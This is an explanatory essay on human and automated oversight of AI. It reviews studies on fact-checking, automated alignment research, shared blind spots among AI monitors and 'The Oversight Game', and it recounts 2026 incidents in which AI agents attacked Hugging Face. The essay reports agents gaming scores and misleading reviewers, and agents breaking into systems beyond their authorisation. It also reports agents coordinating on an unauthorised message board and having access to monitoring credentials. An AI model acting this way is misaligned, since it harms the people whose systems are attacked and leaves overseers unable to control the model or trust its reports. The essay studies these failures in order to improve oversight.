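*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for keeping people in the loop even if AI becomes better than people at rating AI outputs. The first is that AI's abilities are uneven, so people may still do better on some problems, and a team whose members have different weaknesses is harder to fool.

Their second reason is that values change over time. An AI system may become good at predicting what people want, but Jain and colleagues doubt that it could work this out in a completely new situation without consulting anyone. Their third reason is that an advanced AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people.

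People's advantage over AI in unfamiliar situations may not last, as the results on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles suggest. The argument that decisions should reflect human values is more durable, but it doesn't show that a person must judge every case. For example, a breast-screening service could ask women how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall, then apply the answer to every scan.

Jain and colleagues could reply that nobody can ask in advance about a situation nobody has imagined. This is a good reason for people to judge the first few cases of a new kind, but a weaker reason for them to judge the next thousand. Having people judge the first few also depends on somebody noticing that those cases are new.

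### Helping people to judge

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people assess work that they couldn't assess alone. Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested it on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences that skilled raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate, all taken from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

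The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters, recruited online and not chosen for their skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of five or six people per sentence raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

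That is about 30 more correct sentences than the AI got alone. It took roughly 1,500 human ratings, or about two hours of work for each extra right answer. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then showed parts of the AI's work to separate groups of about 72 people, while another group worked without help. The table compares the groups with and without help on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

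| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
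| Arguments for two opposing verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning. Those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they made enough extra mistakes when it was wrong to cancel out the benefit. Only search results with quoted evidence clearly raised accuracy overall. They raised it from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong, probably because the quotes saved people some searching but left them to draw their own conclusions.

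In a further round, the researchers collected more ratings with this kind of help and again took majority verdicts. Combining these with the AI's more confident verdicts gave an accuracy of 91.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part. Later, the accuracy of unassisted individuals on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the quoted evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation should therefore retest its reviewers' tools as the reviewers gain experience.

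This study shows that people can improve on an AI system that outperforms them on average. But the researchers needed correct answers to find out where people did better than the AI, and skilled raters could still establish those answers. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI improves.

They describe other results on amplified oversight as mixed. CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in AI-written code, beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debates between AI systems helped human judges only when the debaters knew something that the judges didn't.

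### Letting AI review the cases

Another position is that AI should take over the case-by-case work while people set its goals, audit the results and keep the power to stop it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People would choose or build the tests, AI agents would search for training methods that improve the results, and people would refine the best methods. In the study, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers cost $150.

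For people to keep control under this arrangement, a weaker supervisor has to be able to guide a stronger system. Researchers study this by having a weak model train a stronger one. They measure the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60 and the strong model could score 80 with ideal training, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75 after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap.

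Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the search for better methods. Two people spent seven days adapting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models on chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97 for about $18,000. Their best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

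The agents could search this way because a server scored each attempt against known answers. People who supervise a system on questions they can't answer wouldn't have such a server. Some agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these attempts.

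Chen and colleagues gave newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, ten known failures to fix in small models. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. If a model scored b on a test before training and x afterwards, the method had closed

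(x − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results for three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall.

The best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in audits that used simulated conversations.

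For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck.

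In an early test of a weaker model improving a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was training, which had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also chose the data to raise the score on the same kind of audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen test.

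None of this helps with a failure that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a test, their agents would have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. This might work for problems that develop gradually, but a new kind of failure would still go unaddressed until somebody noticed it and built a test.

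### When an AI overseer has the same blind spots

Bowkis and colleagues raise the most serious objection to automating review, and it applies even if no AI system tries to deceive people. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps establish whether the next is safe. Somebody has to judge how well tests predict behaviour in use and combine many results into one estimate of risk. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and AI systems that learn from human feedback may repeat them.

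If the AI overseers share weights, training data and training methods, they are also likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose that no copy of a model can recognise a share b of harmful actions, and that each copy independently misses a share q of the others. The share that k copies all miss is

b + (1 − b)qᵏ.

If b and q are both 5%, one copy misses about 10% of harmful actions, and five copies together still miss 5%. If the copies' errors were unrelated, all five would miss only about one harmful action in 110,000. An organisation that assumed unrelated errors would greatly overestimate its safety, even if it had measured each copy's miss rate correctly.

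In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents and the monitor that approved their code before it ran were based on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. The monitors could read the agents' reasoning, which probably helped them catch cheating. The true share may still be higher, because they may have missed cheating that the model is poor at recognising. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

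A model from another company would have different weights, but it may have learned from much of the same text and from people with similar biases. It would also miss a danger that doesn't appear in the information it receives. Giving the overseer different information, such as the effects of a command as well as its text, may therefore help more than adding another copy. Measuring how many of the first model's misses the second one catches is the direct way to check for shared blind spots.

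Supporters of automation can reply that people also share biases, and that their plan starts with failures that tests can measure. This reply is convincing where mistakes are survivable and eventually discovered. For instance, a cancer screening service learns about some missed cancers within two years and can adjust its system. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the decision to release a very capable AI system, because overestimating its safety could lead to catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

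### Could human review do more harm than good?

A third position is that human review will add little as AI improves, and may do harm. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues reject one version of this position, that better alignment will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Ben Green comes closest to the claim about harm. He argues that ineffective oversight gives faulty algorithms false legitimacy, but he doesn't propose letting them run without human oversight.

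The best argument for this position is that once a system's error rate is low enough, an ordinary reviewer adds more errors than she corrects. On average, people and AI working together have also done worse than the better of the two alone. In the trial of coding approvals, testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the software missed.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated AI systems reliable enough to make oversight unnecessary. They also argue that no system can suit everyone, because users' needs conflict. Training on human approval won't solve this if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that discourage scrutiny.

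These are good reasons to doubt that AI will become perfect, but they don't show that a tired reviewer helps. A stronger objection is that average accuracy can hide a single fault that affects thousands of decisions at once. The badly set cut-off in Google's mammogram system was such a fault, and researchers found it by comparing recall rates. Someone who holds the third position could accept this and still oppose having a person check every case. The third position's argument is therefore a reason to drop much routine review, but not to remove the people who watch the overall results and can suspend the system.

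### Letting the system choose when to ask

If people can't check everything, the system could choose when to involve them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when this would be safe. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and a control layer chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, a person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The proposed action goes ahead unless the control layer asks and the person oversees, in which case the person can replace the action or shut the system down.

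If the control layer plays, the person can't intervene, even if she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to represent situations where forcing an intervention would be impossible or too expensive. In these situations, safety depends on whether the system asks.

Their main guarantee requires that the expected long-term rewards of the AI and the person have the form

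V_AI = Φ + U_AI and V_H = Φ + U_H.

Both players' payoffs include Φ. U_AI depends only on how the person behaves, and U_H depends only on how the AI behaves. Suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one situation. U_AI stays the same, so if the AI gains, Φ must have risen, which gives the person the same gain. She could lose overall only if U_H fell. The guarantee therefore needs a second condition, that U_H never falls when the AI asks less. If both conditions hold, any such switch that benefits the AI can't harm the person.

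A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If the players can behave completely safely, the safe behavior that needs the least oversight is then stable, meaning that neither player can improve on it alone without risking an unsafe action.

However, the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, which is hardest to do for unfamiliar ones. The AI must also be pursuing the shared reward. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the person may lose as much as

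4κ / (1 − γ)

when the AI switches to playing, where γ is the weight that each step's reward has relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 40. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50, so even a small difference in goals can make the guarantee very weak over a long task.

That experiment used a simulated grid in which the base system had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated person could recognise an immediately dangerous move but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random safe moves. After training, the players avoided the lava completely, while asking and overseeing at about 28% of steps. This suggests that an overseer can be useful without being better at the task. But the players learned where to ask by trying repeatedly and sometimes hitting the lava, and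 a real system may not get to practise with a new hazard.

In the second experiment, an AI agent carried out tasks with incomplete instructions, such as placing a financial trade when the user hadn't given an amount. After training, it asked the person at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. A language model also played the person, so the experiment doesn't show how a busy human overseer would respond. Overman and Bayati say testing with real people still needs to be done.

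### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Fortune's summary of Hugging Face's account dates the attack to 9–13 July, but Reuters gave the start as 11 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal software, linked it to its cybersecurity tests and began revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke other credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

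By these dates, OpenAI made the connection 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Paganini (2026) summarises an earlier Reuters report that also said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's report contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

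Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had some indication of trouble well before July's attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour from 26 June onwards and found that they had coordinated the attack through a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Because the planning was in writing, a monitor that read the board might have raised an alarm.

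Any alarm would have had to work quickly. According to Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, so someone reading a daily summary could easily have been too late. An automatic pause, followed by a call to a person with the authority to keep the agents stopped, would have had a better chance of stopping them in time.

The monitoring also has to be out of the agents' reach. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. One of the lessons in OpenAI's technical report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be robust and independent of one another. Otherwise, a single failure could disable several of them.

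Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also broke into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it couldn't identify a single cause. It has added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty security exercise that the model can't solve by permitted means. These tests target a failure Anthropic has already seen, and the company says it's still difficult to reliably find the most concerning behaviour before release.
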